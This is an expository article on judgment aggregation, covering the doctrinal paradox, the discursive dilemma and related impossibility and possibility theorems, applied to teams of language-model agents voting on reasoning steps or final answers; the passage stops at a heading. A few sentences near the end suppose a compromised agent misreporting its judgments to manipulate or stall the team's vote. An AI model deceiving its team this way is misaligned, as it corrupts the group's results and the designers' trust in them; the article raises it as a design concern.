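# Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma when teams of AI agents vote on chains of reasoning

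## The paradox and the two ways to vote on a verdict with several steps

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions into group answers. Courts face this problem when several judges rule on one case, as do hiring committees, expert panels, and teams of language-model agents, in which several models, or several runs of one model, work on a problem and then vote. The field grew out of a puzzle in which a group whose members all reason correctly can reach one verdict by voting on the reasons and the opposite verdict by voting on the verdict itself.

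Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof Judgment Aggregation*, illustrate the puzzle with a university committee, an example they credit to Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*. Three members must decide whether a colleague deserves tenure, that is, a permanent post. Under the university's rules the candidate deserves it if and only if he or she is good at teaching and good at research. The members' opinions are these:

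| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Tenure if and only if both? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members reason correctly. Members 2 and 3 each find one requirement unmet and vote against tenure, as the rules require. But members 1 and 2 agree that the candidate meets the teaching requirement, and members 1 and 3 agree that the candidate meets the research requirement, so each passes two to one. If the committee reasons from those two results, the candidate gets tenure. If the chair asks only whether to grant tenure, members 2 and 3 outvote member 1 and the candidate is denied it. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which questions the chair puts to the vote.

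The claims about teaching and research are the *premises*, the claims or reasoning steps on which a verdict depends. Tenure is the *conclusion*, the verdict that the premises settle. The *connection rule* is the agreed rule for deriving the conclusion from the premises. If *a* stands for good teaching, *b* for good research and *c* for tenure, logicians write the committee's rule as *c* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*), meaning "*c* if and only if *a* and *b*". The *agenda* is the set of propositions put to the vote, and a *judgment set* is one member's yes or no answers to those propositions. A judgment set is consistent if its answers do not contradict one another, and incomplete if it leaves any proposition unanswered.

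In *premise-based voting*, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion by the connection rule. In *conclusion-based voting*, each member reasons privately and the group votes only on the conclusion. In *propositionwise majority voting*, the group takes a separate majority vote on every proposition, including the conclusion. The bottom row of the table shows the results of these separate votes.

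Premise-based voting always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments, but most members may reject the resulting conclusion. Conclusion-based voting follows the majority on the conclusion but gives the group no judgments on the premises. Propositionwise majority voting follows the majority on every proposition, which in the tenure case commits the committee to a contradiction: the candidate teaches well, does good research, deserves tenure if both are true, and does not deserve tenure.

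The paradox arises because different majorities support the two premises. Members vote for tenure only if they belong to both majorities, and only member 1 does. In a larger group, the vote against the conclusion can be more lopsided. Suppose a committee has 101 members, of whom 50 doubt the teaching, another 50 doubt the research and one doubts neither. Each premise passes by 51 votes to 50, but the conclusion fails by 100 to 1. When two premises each win a majority, at least one member must support the conclusion, because any two majorities of the same group share a member.

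With three premises, each premise can win a majority even when no voter, rather than just one, supports the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three workers in an employee-owned company who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts that the guard works, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third thinks the loss is too heavy. Each premise wins by two to one, so premise-based voting imposes a pay sacrifice that none of them supports.

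### Where the problem came from

The starting point was a study of courts. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) criticized legal theory for treating judging as a solitary act, although appeals judges nearly always sit in panels. The paper distinguished votes that collect preferences from votes that collect judgments. When a parent lets three children vote on whether to go to the movies or play miniature golf, the vote collects preferences, and a child who wants golf is not mistaken. When three stewards at a horse race vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, the vote collects judgments, as does a vote on a reasoning step. Stewards who disagree must accept that at least one of them is wrong, which gives each a reason to look again.

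Mongin (2012) points out in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* that the paradox first appears in an article Kornhauser published alone in 1992, not in the 1986 article that many writers cite. It becomes central in Kornhauser and Sager (1993), *The One and the Many*. Their standard example is a suit for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and three judges split just as the tenure committee does. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) use the same table in *The Many as One*. Mongin also points out that the example is simplified, because the real cases they examined were too intricate to show the paradox as clearly.

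Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, then argued that the risk extends beyond law to any group that makes judgments for reasons, even if it votes on the issues at different times. Suppose, as List and Pettit do, that a political party resolves by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it votes in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier decisions limit how it can consistently vote. Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit modelled it in propositional logic and proved that no voting rule meeting a few plausible conditions can always avoid it. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, later set out the theory for designers of multi-agent systems, whose software agents also have to merge conflicting judgments.

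Authors often use *doctrinal paradox* and *discursive dilemma* as synonyms, and Mongin objects to this with some force. The doctrinal paradox occurs when premise-based and conclusion-based voting give opposite conclusions from the same individual judgments. Neither method contradicts itself, and the paradox makes sense only if someone has already sorted the propositions into premises and a conclusion. The discursive dilemma is the general problem that majority votes on linked propositions can contradict one another even though every voter is consistent. It arises within a single method, propositionwise majority voting, and doesn't require sorting the propositions.

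List and Pettit's model treats the legal rule that connects the steps to the verdict as one more proposition for the judges to vote on, which is why the tenure table has a column for it. Mongin doubts that this suits a court, because judges take the law as given, and a law may be more like a command than a claim that is true or false. The same doubt applies to AI agents when a designer writes "accept only if every step holds" into the program, because the agents never vote on that rule.

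### Three agents and a two-step argument

Now suppose that three language-model agents replace the committee, and each checks the same short argument that a computer program will always stop. Step one is that a counter, a positive whole number, falls by one on every pass through a loop. Step two is that the loop ends when the counter reaches zero. The argument is sound if and only if both steps hold. Agent 1 accepts both steps, agent 2 accepts only step one, and agent 3 accepts only step two.

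In *step-level voting*, another name for premise-based voting, several agents or samples vote on each reasoning step. Here each step passes by two to one, so the team accepts the argument. In *final-answer voting*, or conclusion-based voting, the agents or samples reason separately and vote only on the answer. Agents 2 and 3 each think they have found a flaw, so the team rejects the argument by two to one. One of these verdicts must be wrong, because the loop either ends or does not.

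In much current practice, agents decide on conclusions rather than premises. The voting protocols in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) have each agent cast a single vote, rank the candidates, spread up to 25 points among them or list all those it approves of, but the candidates are always complete solutions. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) outlines related methods, including ensembling, which generates independent reasoning paths and selects among them, and debate, in which agents argue over answers for several rounds. As described there, neither requires the group to settle any single step. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) goes partway towards the premises with a method that uses numerical representations of the sampled answers' reasoning text as well as the answers themselves, but the agents still don't vote on individual steps.

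The analogy between premises and reasoning steps is imperfect, though, which affects how results about committees apply to agents. A committee votes on a fixed agenda, but three agents who solve a problem separately may write three arguments with no step in common. An agent that took a different route has no recorded opinion on another agent's steps, so no majority can form on them. Step-level voting therefore requires a shared agenda. For example, all the agents can judge one written argument, as in the example above, or choose together among candidates for the next step.

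An agent's answer may also not depend on the steps it writes. When member 2 of the tenure committee votes no on research, that judgment is the reason for the vote against tenure. A language model writes its steps before its answer, but it might have given the same answer with a different step two, or with none. In that case a vote on the steps is a vote on text that did not produce the answer, and correcting a step may leave the answer unchanged. The theory assumes that members' conclusions follow from their premises, and an agent can violate that assumption without anyone noticing.

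An answer can also be true even if a step in the argument for it is bad. The committee's rule works in both directions, so weak research means no tenure. Similarly, a bad step makes an argument unsound, but the program may still stop for a reason that isn't in the argument. The committee's table therefore fits agents who vote on whether the argument is sound. If they vote on whether the program stops, agent 2 could consistently reject step two and still vote yes.

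### The case for each procedure

Pettit argues that groups should vote on premises. People who have to live under a decision should be able to challenge it, he says, so the group must have reasons it will stand by. In the workers' case, majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard is effective and that the loss is bearable, yet the group turns the guard down and cannot explain why. Its verdict depended on how far the three majorities happened to overlap, which nobody could dispute on its merits. Pettit calls such a group "unconversable". A group that votes on its premises can state its grounds, and a critic who overturns one of them can ask the group to reconsider its verdict.

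One could reply that the members have reasons even if the group does not, and that it is enough to examine each member's reasons, as readers do with the separate opinions of judges. Pettit answers that groups outlast their members and are often too large for this. His answer is weak for a team of three agents, since a person can read three chains of reasoning, but stronger for a hundred samples.

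A solid argument for conclusion-based voting is that it respects each member's deliberation all the way to the verdict that member would have given alone. Dietrich and List connect it with the liberal idea that a group needs to agree on what to do but may leave the reasons private. They also find it less open to manipulation by members who misreport their views. It can also be useful for AI agents because it can show when a question is hard. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of multi-agent debate on legal questions, found that disagreement in the final vote is a useful sign of difficulty, and that protocols which force a consensus hide it. This sign can fail, as in the workers' case, where the final vote is unanimous even though the workers disagree about every premise.

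Cases in which any one premise is enough to establish the conclusion are harder for Pettit's side. He takes one from Kornhauser and Sager, in which a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Each ground fails by two to one, so premise-based voting denies the retrial, although two of the three judges believe that the law requires it. Most people will feel that this result is wrong.

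Pettit agrees and suggests some solutions. The judges could give more weight to the vote for a retrial and revise a premise to fit it. They could vote on "bad evidence or forced confession" as one proposition, or rule that only a unanimous court may dismiss a ground of appeal. All of these keep the group's judgments consistent, which is his main concern. But a group that revises a premise to keep its verdict is choosing its reasons to fit the verdict, which makes its stated grounds less useful to the critics they were meant for.

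Kornhauser and Sager argue in *The One and the Many* that neither method is always superior, and they object to letting an unconsidered choice of voting protocol decide a case. When the methods conflict, they want the judges to acknowledge it openly and hold a "metavote" on which to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or its rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are. A team of agents could do the same, or its designer could choose the method for them, but only if the system collects votes on both the steps and the answer. A system that records only final answers will reject the argument about the loop without showing that each step had majority support.

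## Theorems on what no voting rule can do

Majority voting on every proposition led the tenure committee into a contradiction. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule, including one with a higher threshold, can meet all four of a set of plausible conditions, even on an agenda as small as the committee's.

That agenda contains two premises, *a* and *b*, their conjunction *a* ∧ *b*, and the negations of all three (¬ means "not"). In the committee's case, "deserves tenure" is another way of writing *a* ∧ *b*, because nobody disputes the university's rule. A *profile* is a list of every member's judgment set. The four conditions are:

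- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile in which each member's judgment set is complete and consistent.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgment set is complete and consistent too.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap judgment sets with one another.
- *Systematicity*: the same pattern of yes votes produces the same group answer, whichever proposition the members are voting on.

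The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that the group's answer can depend only on how many members accept a proposition. In the tenure committee, two members accept *a*, two accept *b* and two accept ¬(*a* ∧ *b*), so the group must accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, ¬*a*, ¬*b* and *a* ∧ *b*, which is also a contradiction.

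We can extend the argument to larger odd-sized committees by adding members in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who rejects everything, which keeps the three counts equal. If half the members of an even-sized committee accept *a* and half reject it, then *a* and ¬*a* have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it covers any threshold. Mongin notes that low thresholds allow the group to accept contradictory propositions and high ones leave questions unanswered. He also presents a stronger version, which he credits to Pauly and van Hees (2006), that replaces anonymity with the weaker requirement that the rule not be a *dictatorship*, where the group always adopts one particular member's judgments.

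Dictatorship arises because smaller and smaller sets of members can decide for the group. A set of members is *winning* if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. By systematicity, the same sets are winning for every proposition. Suppose that members 1 and 2 form a winning set, and so do members 1 and 3. If only the first pair accepts *a* and only the second pair accepts *b*, the group accepts both premises, so it must accept *a* ∧ *b*. Only member 1 accepts *a* ∧ *b*, so member 1 alone is a winning set.

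In general, the overlap of any two winning sets also wins, so there is a smallest winning set contained in all the others. It can't be empty, because the group would then accept whatever nobody accepts. When everyone accepted *a* and rejected *b*, it would reject *a* but accept *a* ∧ *b*. The smallest set also can't contain two people. If one of them accepts *a* and everyone else rejects it, the group must side with that person or with the rest, but neither side contains both people, so neither can win. The smallest winning set is therefore one person, whom the group follows on everything.

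List and Pettit describe the result as a clash between responding to individuals and being rational as a group. Mongin answers that systematicity contributes as much to the result as the other conditions do, and that its only merit is technical convenience. His objection has some force, since a committee might reasonably require more votes to declare someone's research good than to declare it inadequate.

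### Which agendas force a dictatorship

A weaker condition, *independence*, requires the group's answer on each proposition to depend only on the members' answers to that proposition, but allows different standards for different propositions. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved one impossibility theorem with systematicity and another with independence. They used the second to derive the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that only a dictatorship meets a few modest conditions for combining individual rankings into a group ranking when there are at least three options.

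Voting on rankings is a form of judgment aggregation, because a ranking is also a set of yes-or-no judgments, such as "x is better than y". *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) illustrates this with three voters who rank three options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, although each voter's judgments are consistent.

If we require independence instead of systematicity, the tenure committee can avoid the impossibility. It can accept each proposition (good teaching, good research, tenure) when every member accepts it, and reject it otherwise. Everyone accepts tenure exactly when everyone accepts both premises, so the group never contradicts itself. This veto rule is anonymous and independent, and it follows the members whenever they all agree. It violates systematicity because accepting a proposition takes every vote, while rejecting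 it takes only one.

Independence therefore forces a dictatorship only when the propositions have tighter links. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, give the exact boundary, which they credit to Dokow and Holzman, with parts due to Dietrich and List and, earlier, to Nehring and Puppe. An agenda forces a dictatorship on a group of three or more if it has two properties:

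- It is *totally blocked*, meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. One proposition conditionally entails another if it implies it with the help of other propositions on the agenda that are compatible with the first and don't settle the second by themselves. Good teaching, for example, conditionally entails weak research, given that the candidate does not deserve tenure.
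- It is *even-number-negatable*, meaning that some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. A set is minimal inconsistent if it is contradictory but dropping any one member removes the contradiction. An example is {*a*, *b*, ¬(*a* ∧ *b*)}, which becomes consistent if *a* and *b* both change to no.

On an agenda with both properties, only a dictatorship satisfies independence, follows unanimous opinion and always gives complete and consistent results. If the agenda lacks either property, some non-dictatorial rule also meets these conditions.

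The committee's agenda is not totally blocked, because no chain of implications leads from rejecting one proposition to accepting another. Weak teaching implies no tenure, and denying tenure can count against a premise but never for one. The veto rule depends on this asymmetry.

The result changes if the agenda includes the connection rule, *c* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*), as a fourth proposition, which is List and Pettit's version. Under classical logic, a member who rejects the rule and thinks the teaching poor must then accept tenure, so rejecting some propositions can now commit a member to accepting another. The agenda becomes totally blocked, and dictatorship follows. A designer can therefore keep the veto rule available by fixing the connection rule in the program instead of letting the agents vote on it. Dietrich and Mongin prefer a logic in which rejecting the connection rule leaves the verdict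 open, since few people would think that objecting to the tenure rule commits a member to granting tenure.

Restating the propositions in terms of possibility and necessity does not always help. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) covers groups that judge only what must or may hold, not plain factual claims. Even when the agenda is built from a single proposition by repeatedly applying "necessarily", some ways of linking the possible situations mean that any rule that respects unanimity and treats yes and no symmetrically must be a dictatorship.

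### When only the premises need independent votes

The theorems so far treat premises and conclusions alike, but premise-based voting does not. Dietrich and Mongin build this distinction into the theory by requiring independence only for propositions designated as premises. They add a modest requirement that the group accept any proposition, premise or not, that every member accepts.

In a group of at least three, these demands make one member a dictator over the premises if and only if (1) some minimal inconsistent set contains at least three premises, (2) some minimal inconsistent set can be made consistent by negating an even number of its premises, and (3) chains of conditional entailment connect every premise to every other, counting negations as premises. If the premises also always settle everything else on the agenda, the dictator decides the whole agenda.

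When a verdict rests on two premises, premise-based majority voting cannot overturn a unanimous verdict, because each minimal inconsistent set contains at most two premises and any two majorities share at least one voter. With three premises it can, because the three majorities may have no voter in common, as in the workers' case.

No change to the counting will fix the workers' problem if the new rule is even-handed, meaning that it treats all the premises alike, and yes and no alike. Dietrich and Mongin show that the condition about chains is not needed for even-handed rules, and the workers' agenda meets the other two conditions. Majority voting on the premises is even-handed and is not a dictatorship, so it must sometimes override a unanimous group. The same is true when agents vote on the steps of an argument that is sound if and only if all of its steps hold. With three or more steps,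 the only even-handed way to guarantee that the team never accepts an argument every agent rejects is to copy one agent. Giving every agent a veto on each step also guarantees this, but then one mistaken agent can block a sound argument.

### Estimates that need not be yes or no

Many groups estimate quantities instead of answering yes or no. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. For example, three experts might forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), employment, and gross domestic product (GDP), all agreeing that GDP is productivity times employment.

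| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Productivity times employment equals GDP in every expert's row, but not in the median or average row. The median productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages imply 3,090 billion, while the average GDP is 3,016 billion. The median row is inconsistent because two of its figures come from expert 3 and the third from expert 1. The same kind of mismatch could occur if language-model agents each worked out several linked figures and a program took the median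 of each figure separately.

In the general model, an *evaluation* assigns a value to every issue. Some evaluations count as consistent, which in the GDP example are those where productivity times employment equals GDP. An *aggregation rule* turns the members' evaluations into one for the group. A problem is *non-simple* if it has a minimal inconsistent combination of values for more than two issues, meaning that the values are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is dropped. Productivity of 100 thousand, employment of 30 million and GDP of 2,000 billion is such a combination. The tenure committee's problem is also non-simple, since good teaching, good research and no tenure are inconsistent together, but any two of them are consistent.

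Dietrich and List propose six conditions for a good rule:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every profile of consistent evaluations | The median, used only when members' opinions line up in a suitable order |
| Collective rationality | The group's evaluation is consistent | The median, or a majority vote, on each issue |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which evaluation | Dictatorship |
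| Pairwise neutrality | If a subgroup can carry one evaluation against another, it could also carry the second against the first | The veto rule, on the tenure agenda |
| Issuewise independence | The group's value for an issue depends only on members' values for that issue | Premise-based voting, distance-based rules, global plurality |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a member adopts the group's evaluation, the group's evaluation does not change | Averaging |

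Their Theorem 1 shows that, for any non-simple problem, no rule satisfies all six conditions. It covers many realistic cases in which one quantity depends on two or more others, whereas earlier theorems about non-binary issues required the issues to be linked in highly structured ways.

The tenure committee shows how the conditions combine. Suppose two members say yes to everything, one says no to everything, and the group adopts the lone member's answers. By anonymity and pairwise neutrality, the group would also adopt the answers of a lone member who said yes to everything against two who said no. Now suppose one of the two outvoted members switches to no on everything. By reinforcement monotonicity, the group's answers stay at no. But only one member now says yes, so the group's answers should be yes, which is a contradiction. The lone member therefore can't prevail. A longer argument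 of the same kind excludes mixed results such as good teaching, weak research and no tenure.

So two members who agree on everything must determine the group's judgments against a third who disagrees on everything. Independence then extends this result to the original tenure table. Teaching and research each have two yes votes, so both pass, but tenure has only one, so it fails. The conditions therefore force the committee back to majority voting on each proposition, which violates collective rationality.

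### What the practical rules give up

Averaging can satisfy a constraint that is a simple sum, such as total spending equals wages plus rent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. It still fails reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and the other half say 20, the average is 15, but if someone then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises. With a product, as in the GDP example, averaging also breaks the constraint.

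The rules in the table that give up only issuewise independence are the most useful for a group that wants a full set of consistent answers. Premise-based voting can use the median on each premise instead of a majority vote. In the macroeconomic example, with productivity and employment as the premises, the panel's GDP forecast becomes 2,756 billion regardless of the experts' own GDP forecasts. *Global plurality* adopts the complete evaluation that more members hold than any other. This works poorly when the agenda is long, since few members may agree on every item.

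A *distance-based rule* chooses the consistent evaluation that is closest in total to the members' evaluations. Suppose that a committee has seven members. Two say yes to everything, three accept only the teaching and two accept only the research. Majorities approve the teaching by five to two and the research by four to three, but reject tenure by five to two. If the distance between two judgment sets is the number of questions on which they differ, the four consistent possibilities score as follows:

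| Group's judgment set | Total distance from the seven members |
|---|---|
| Good teaching, good research, tenure | 10 |
| Good teaching, weak research, no tenure | 8 |
| Weak teaching, good research, no tenure | 10 |
| Weak teaching, weak research, no tenure | 11 |

The rule picks the second row. It overturns the narrowest of the three majorities, the one on research.

Now suppose that the two members who accepted only the research come to accept the teaching too, and so vote yes on everything. Four members now do so, and the rule grants tenure. The group's answer on research has changed from no to yes, although nobody changed their vote on research. This can happen when a rule gives up independence. Dietrich and List don't find it obviously wrong. They ask why a group's view on GDP should ignore its members' views on productivity and employment, which seem relevant to it. They defend independence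 on grounds of honesty instead.

### Why honest voting requires independence

A rule is manipulable on an issue if a member who disagrees with the group's value can move it towards his or her own by misreporting. A non-manipulable rule that satisfies universality must also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity (Theorem 2 of the 2026 paper). The argument requires the values on each issue to be ordered from low to high, with "no" lower than "yes".

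Suppose first that independence fails on some issue. Then there are two profiles in which each member's value for that issue is the same, but the group's value differs. We can change the first profile into the second, one member at a time, and universality guarantees that the rule gives a result at each stage. At some stage, one member's switch must change the group's value, say from lower to higher, although that member's own value for the issue does not change.

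If the member's own value is above the lower group value, someone who sincerely holds the first evaluation can raise the group's value by reporting the second. Otherwise, the member's value is below the higher group value, and someone who sincerely holds the second evaluation can lower the group's value by reporting the first. So a member who holds one of the two evaluations always has a reason to misreport. In the seven-member committee, the two members who thought well of the research could have reversed the group's verdict on the research by pretending to think well of the teaching.

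Now suppose that reinforcement monotonicity fails, so a member adopts the group's evaluation and the group's value on some issue then changes. The member now disagrees with the group on that issue. They can restore the old result, which matches what they now believe, by reporting their earlier evaluation, so the rule is again manipulable.

Theorem 3 states that, for a non-simple problem, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. By Theorem 2, a rule that did would also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, and Theorem 1 shows that no rule can meet all six conditions for such a problem.

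Members cannot manipulate the median on each issue. A member whose estimate is above the median cannot raise it by reporting a higher number, and reporting a lower one can only leave it unchanged or lower it. However, the medians on different issues can be inconsistent with each other. Premise-based voting restores consistency and still prevents members from manipulating the premises, but they can manipulate the conclusion. For example, Expert 2, who expects a GDP of 3,393 billion, could raise the panel's derived figure from 2,756 to 3,016 billion by reporting productivity of 120 thousand instead of 87 thousand.

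How much this matters depends on the members. Dietrich and List note that people may not manipulate even when they can, if they know little about the others' judgments or care about being truthful. This applies to a team of agents too. If a designer has good grounds to think that every agent reports what it computes, Theorem 2 gives little reason to insist on independence, and using a distance-based or premise-based rule is less of a problem than it would be in a committee of rivals. If one agent may be compromised, there is again reason to insist on independence.

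### Limits of the theorems

Universality requires a rule to handle every possible profile, so a single failure disqualifies it, even on a profile that never occurs in practice. With three members and the two-premise agenda there are 64 profiles, since each member has four consistent judgment sets to choose from. Majority voting on every proposition produces a contradiction in six of them, the one in the tenure table and its reorderings. The theorems don't address how often these profiles occur, which depends on how opinions vary within real groups. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) showed that the impossibility disappears when members' opinions have a suitable structure.

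The theorems also treat all failures of collective rationality equally, however much they matter. In the macroeconomic table, the median GDP is about 5 percent above the figure that the other two medians imply, and a panel might attribute the gap to rounding or fix it with a footnote. A court that finds every ground for liability proven and then finds no liability can't do either.

Finally, the theorems assume that each member's own judgments are complete and consistent, but a language model's judgments may not be. Some contradictions in a team of agents may therefore come from a single member, and changing the voting rule would not address their cause.

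## Theorems on when majority votes are consistent

Majority voting produces a contradiction on only six of the tenure committee's 64 possible profiles, so the committee could safely vote on every proposition if those six never arose. In 2002, List described a condition that rules them out. A profile is *unidimensionally aligned* if the members can be ordered in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The accepting side may differ between propositions, but the order must stay the same.

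List's example has five members, and the tenure committee's questions fit it if the members also vote on the connection rule:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at teaching? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good at research? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Deserves tenure? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tenure if and only if both? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

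Member 1 would grant tenure for research alone and so rejects the rule. The members are aligned because their answers in each row change at most once from left to right. The majority column matches the column of member 3, the middle member.

When members are aligned, they can be ordered from left to right so that, on each proposition, all who accept it stand to one side of all who reject it. If the number of members is odd and the middle member accepts a proposition, any members who reject it must be on the same side of the middle member. Everyone on the other side accepts it, and together with the middle member they form a majority. The same argument works for a proposition that the middle member rejects. The majority therefore agrees with the middle member on everything, and since that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too. With an even number of members, the group accepts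 what both middle members accept, and it leaves a proposition open only when the vote on it is tied.

The original tenure committee cannot form such a line. Member 1 alone supports tenure, member 2 alone rejects the research, and member 3 alone rejects the teaching. Each of the three would therefore have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

List compares his result to the economist Duncan Black's 1948 theorem that the median voter's favourite option wins when the options lie on a single left-to-right scale. Alignment can be interpreted similarly if each member has a position on one scale, such as liberal to conservative, and each proposition has a threshold on that scale, with everyone on one side accepting it and everyone on the other side rejecting it. The members then disagree about the answers but agree on the scale along which they differ.

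List also proved that majority voting is the only rule on aligned profiles that meets List and Pettit's other conditions, if tied propositions may be left undecided.

### Weaker conditions

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, looked for less demanding conditions. They allowed members to leave questions unanswered, and found three relatives of alignment that also guarantee consistent majorities:

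- *Unidimensional orderedness*: the members can stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition are all neighbours. Suppose five people stand in political order. The three on the left accept more government spending, the three on the right want more spent on defence, and only the third and fourth think that accepting the one means accepting the other. The fifth has no view on this link. Its supporters then have non-supporters on both sides, so the profile is ordered but not aligned.
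- *Single-plateauedness*: the propositions stand in a line instead, and each member accepts an unbroken stretch of them. Climate claims could run from pessimistic to optimistic: emissions will soar, hurricanes will double, soaring emissions would double the hurricanes, and then the negations of these claims in the same order. A pessimist accepts the first three, a moderate the second to fourth, and an optimist the fourth and fifth.
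- *Single-canyonedness*: the propositions that each member does *not* accept form an unbroken stretch. Suppose that four reviewers consider four unrelated claims, with the negations, which nobody accepts, in the middle of the line. One reviewer accepts all four claims, another only the first two, another only the last two, and another only the first and last.

Majority votes are consistent in a plateau arrangement if each person's judgments are. Any two majorities share a member, so someone accepts both the leftmost and the rightmost propositions that win a majority. That person also accepts everything between them, and so accepts everything the group accepts. The same proof applies to a canyon arrangement, because moving the second half of the line in front of the first turns it into a plateau arrangement.

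Alignment implies all three of these relaxed conditions, and when every member answers every question, all four conditions are equivalent. The relaxations therefore help only when some members leave answers blank.

A more useful relaxation lets the order of the line vary by topic. Suppose the agenda covers both whether emissions will cause hurricanes and whether rising emissions call for a carbon tax. Someone may be pessimistic about the climate and sceptical about taxes, so no single line fits both topics. Dietrich and List show that majority voting is still consistent if there is a suitable line for each minimal inconsistent set taken together with the negations of its members. This works because any inconsistent majority outcome must contain one of these sets, and the line for each set prevents the majority from accepting all its members.

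If every member answers every question, some of these sets don't need to be checked. For example, "a", "if a then b", "if b then c" and "not c" contradict one another, but the first two imply "b", which already contradicts the last two, so it is enough to check the shorter set of "b", "if b then c" and "not c".

*Value-restriction*, which involves no ordering along a line, requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no member accepts together. The two cannot then both win a majority, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both. On the tenure agenda, the relevant set is good teaching, good research and no tenure. Value-restriction therefore holds if the committee lacks at least one of three kinds of member: those who accept both premises, only the teaching premise or only the research premise. Any such committee is also aligned, so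 the conditions still coincide on this small agenda.

With three premises, majority votes can be consistent even when the agents cannot be ordered on a line. Suppose four agents check a three-step argument. Two accept step one and reject step two, and the other two do the reverse. Within each pair, one agent accepts step three and the other rejects it. The first two steps cannot both pass, so the votes cannot contradict each other. But no line works, because steps one and three split the agents into different pairs, and a line of four can be divided into two pairs in only one place.

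Majority votes can be consistent even without value-restriction. If three members of a five-member committee accept both premises, one accepts only the teaching and one only the research, then all three kinds of member are present and value-restriction fails. Yet each premise passes by four to one and tenure by three to two, which is consistent. Majority votes are consistent exactly when every minimal inconsistent set contains some proposition without majority support. Dietrich and List call this condition *majority-consistency*. It depends on how many members hold each view, whereas the other conditions depend only on which views are present. The other conditions are therefore easier to interpret, but a single eccentric member can violate them even when the majority vote stays consistent.

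### Misreports that leave the domain

Dietrich and List (2007) point out that majority voting on the aligned domain is also non-manipulable, for the same reason as the median on each issue. A member who disagrees with the group's answer on a proposition is already voting against it, and votes on other propositions don't affect its count.

However, the definition of manipulation compares only profiles inside the domain, and a misreport can produce a profile outside it. Suppose that member 1 accepts the candidate's teaching and research, member 2 accepts only the teaching, and member 3 accepts neither. These members are aligned from lenient to strict, and the majority agrees with member 2, accepting the teaching but rejecting the research and tenure. If member 3 falsely claims to accept the research, the votes match the original tenure table, and the majority contradicts itself by accepting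 both the teaching and the research but rejecting tenure.

Member 3 has gained nothing under the definition, because the vote on teaching is unchanged and the vote on research has moved away from member 3's real opinion. The argument for non-manipulability does not depend on alignment, so it applies to majority voting on any profile. Alignment makes the majority judgments consistent, and one false report can destroy that consistency.

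The loss matters if, for example, the committee responds to contradictions by discarding all its findings and referring the case to someone else. Member 3 can then lie about the research to remove the finding of good teaching, which he or she disagrees with. The combined procedure is manipulable even though the majority vote inside it is not. A compromised agent could lie in the same way to stall a team whose program stops whenever the votes conflict.

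A designer could prevent this by deciding in advance which judgment sets members may submit. Alignment alone does not provide such a list, because whether one member's answers fit depends on what the others have submitted, and Dietrich and List note in the 2010 paper that a practical ballot cannot work that way. A fixed rule could, for instance, forbid combining weak teaching with good research. No lie could then produce a contradiction on the tenure agenda, but a member who held the forbidden view could not vote truthfully.

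### Raising the quota

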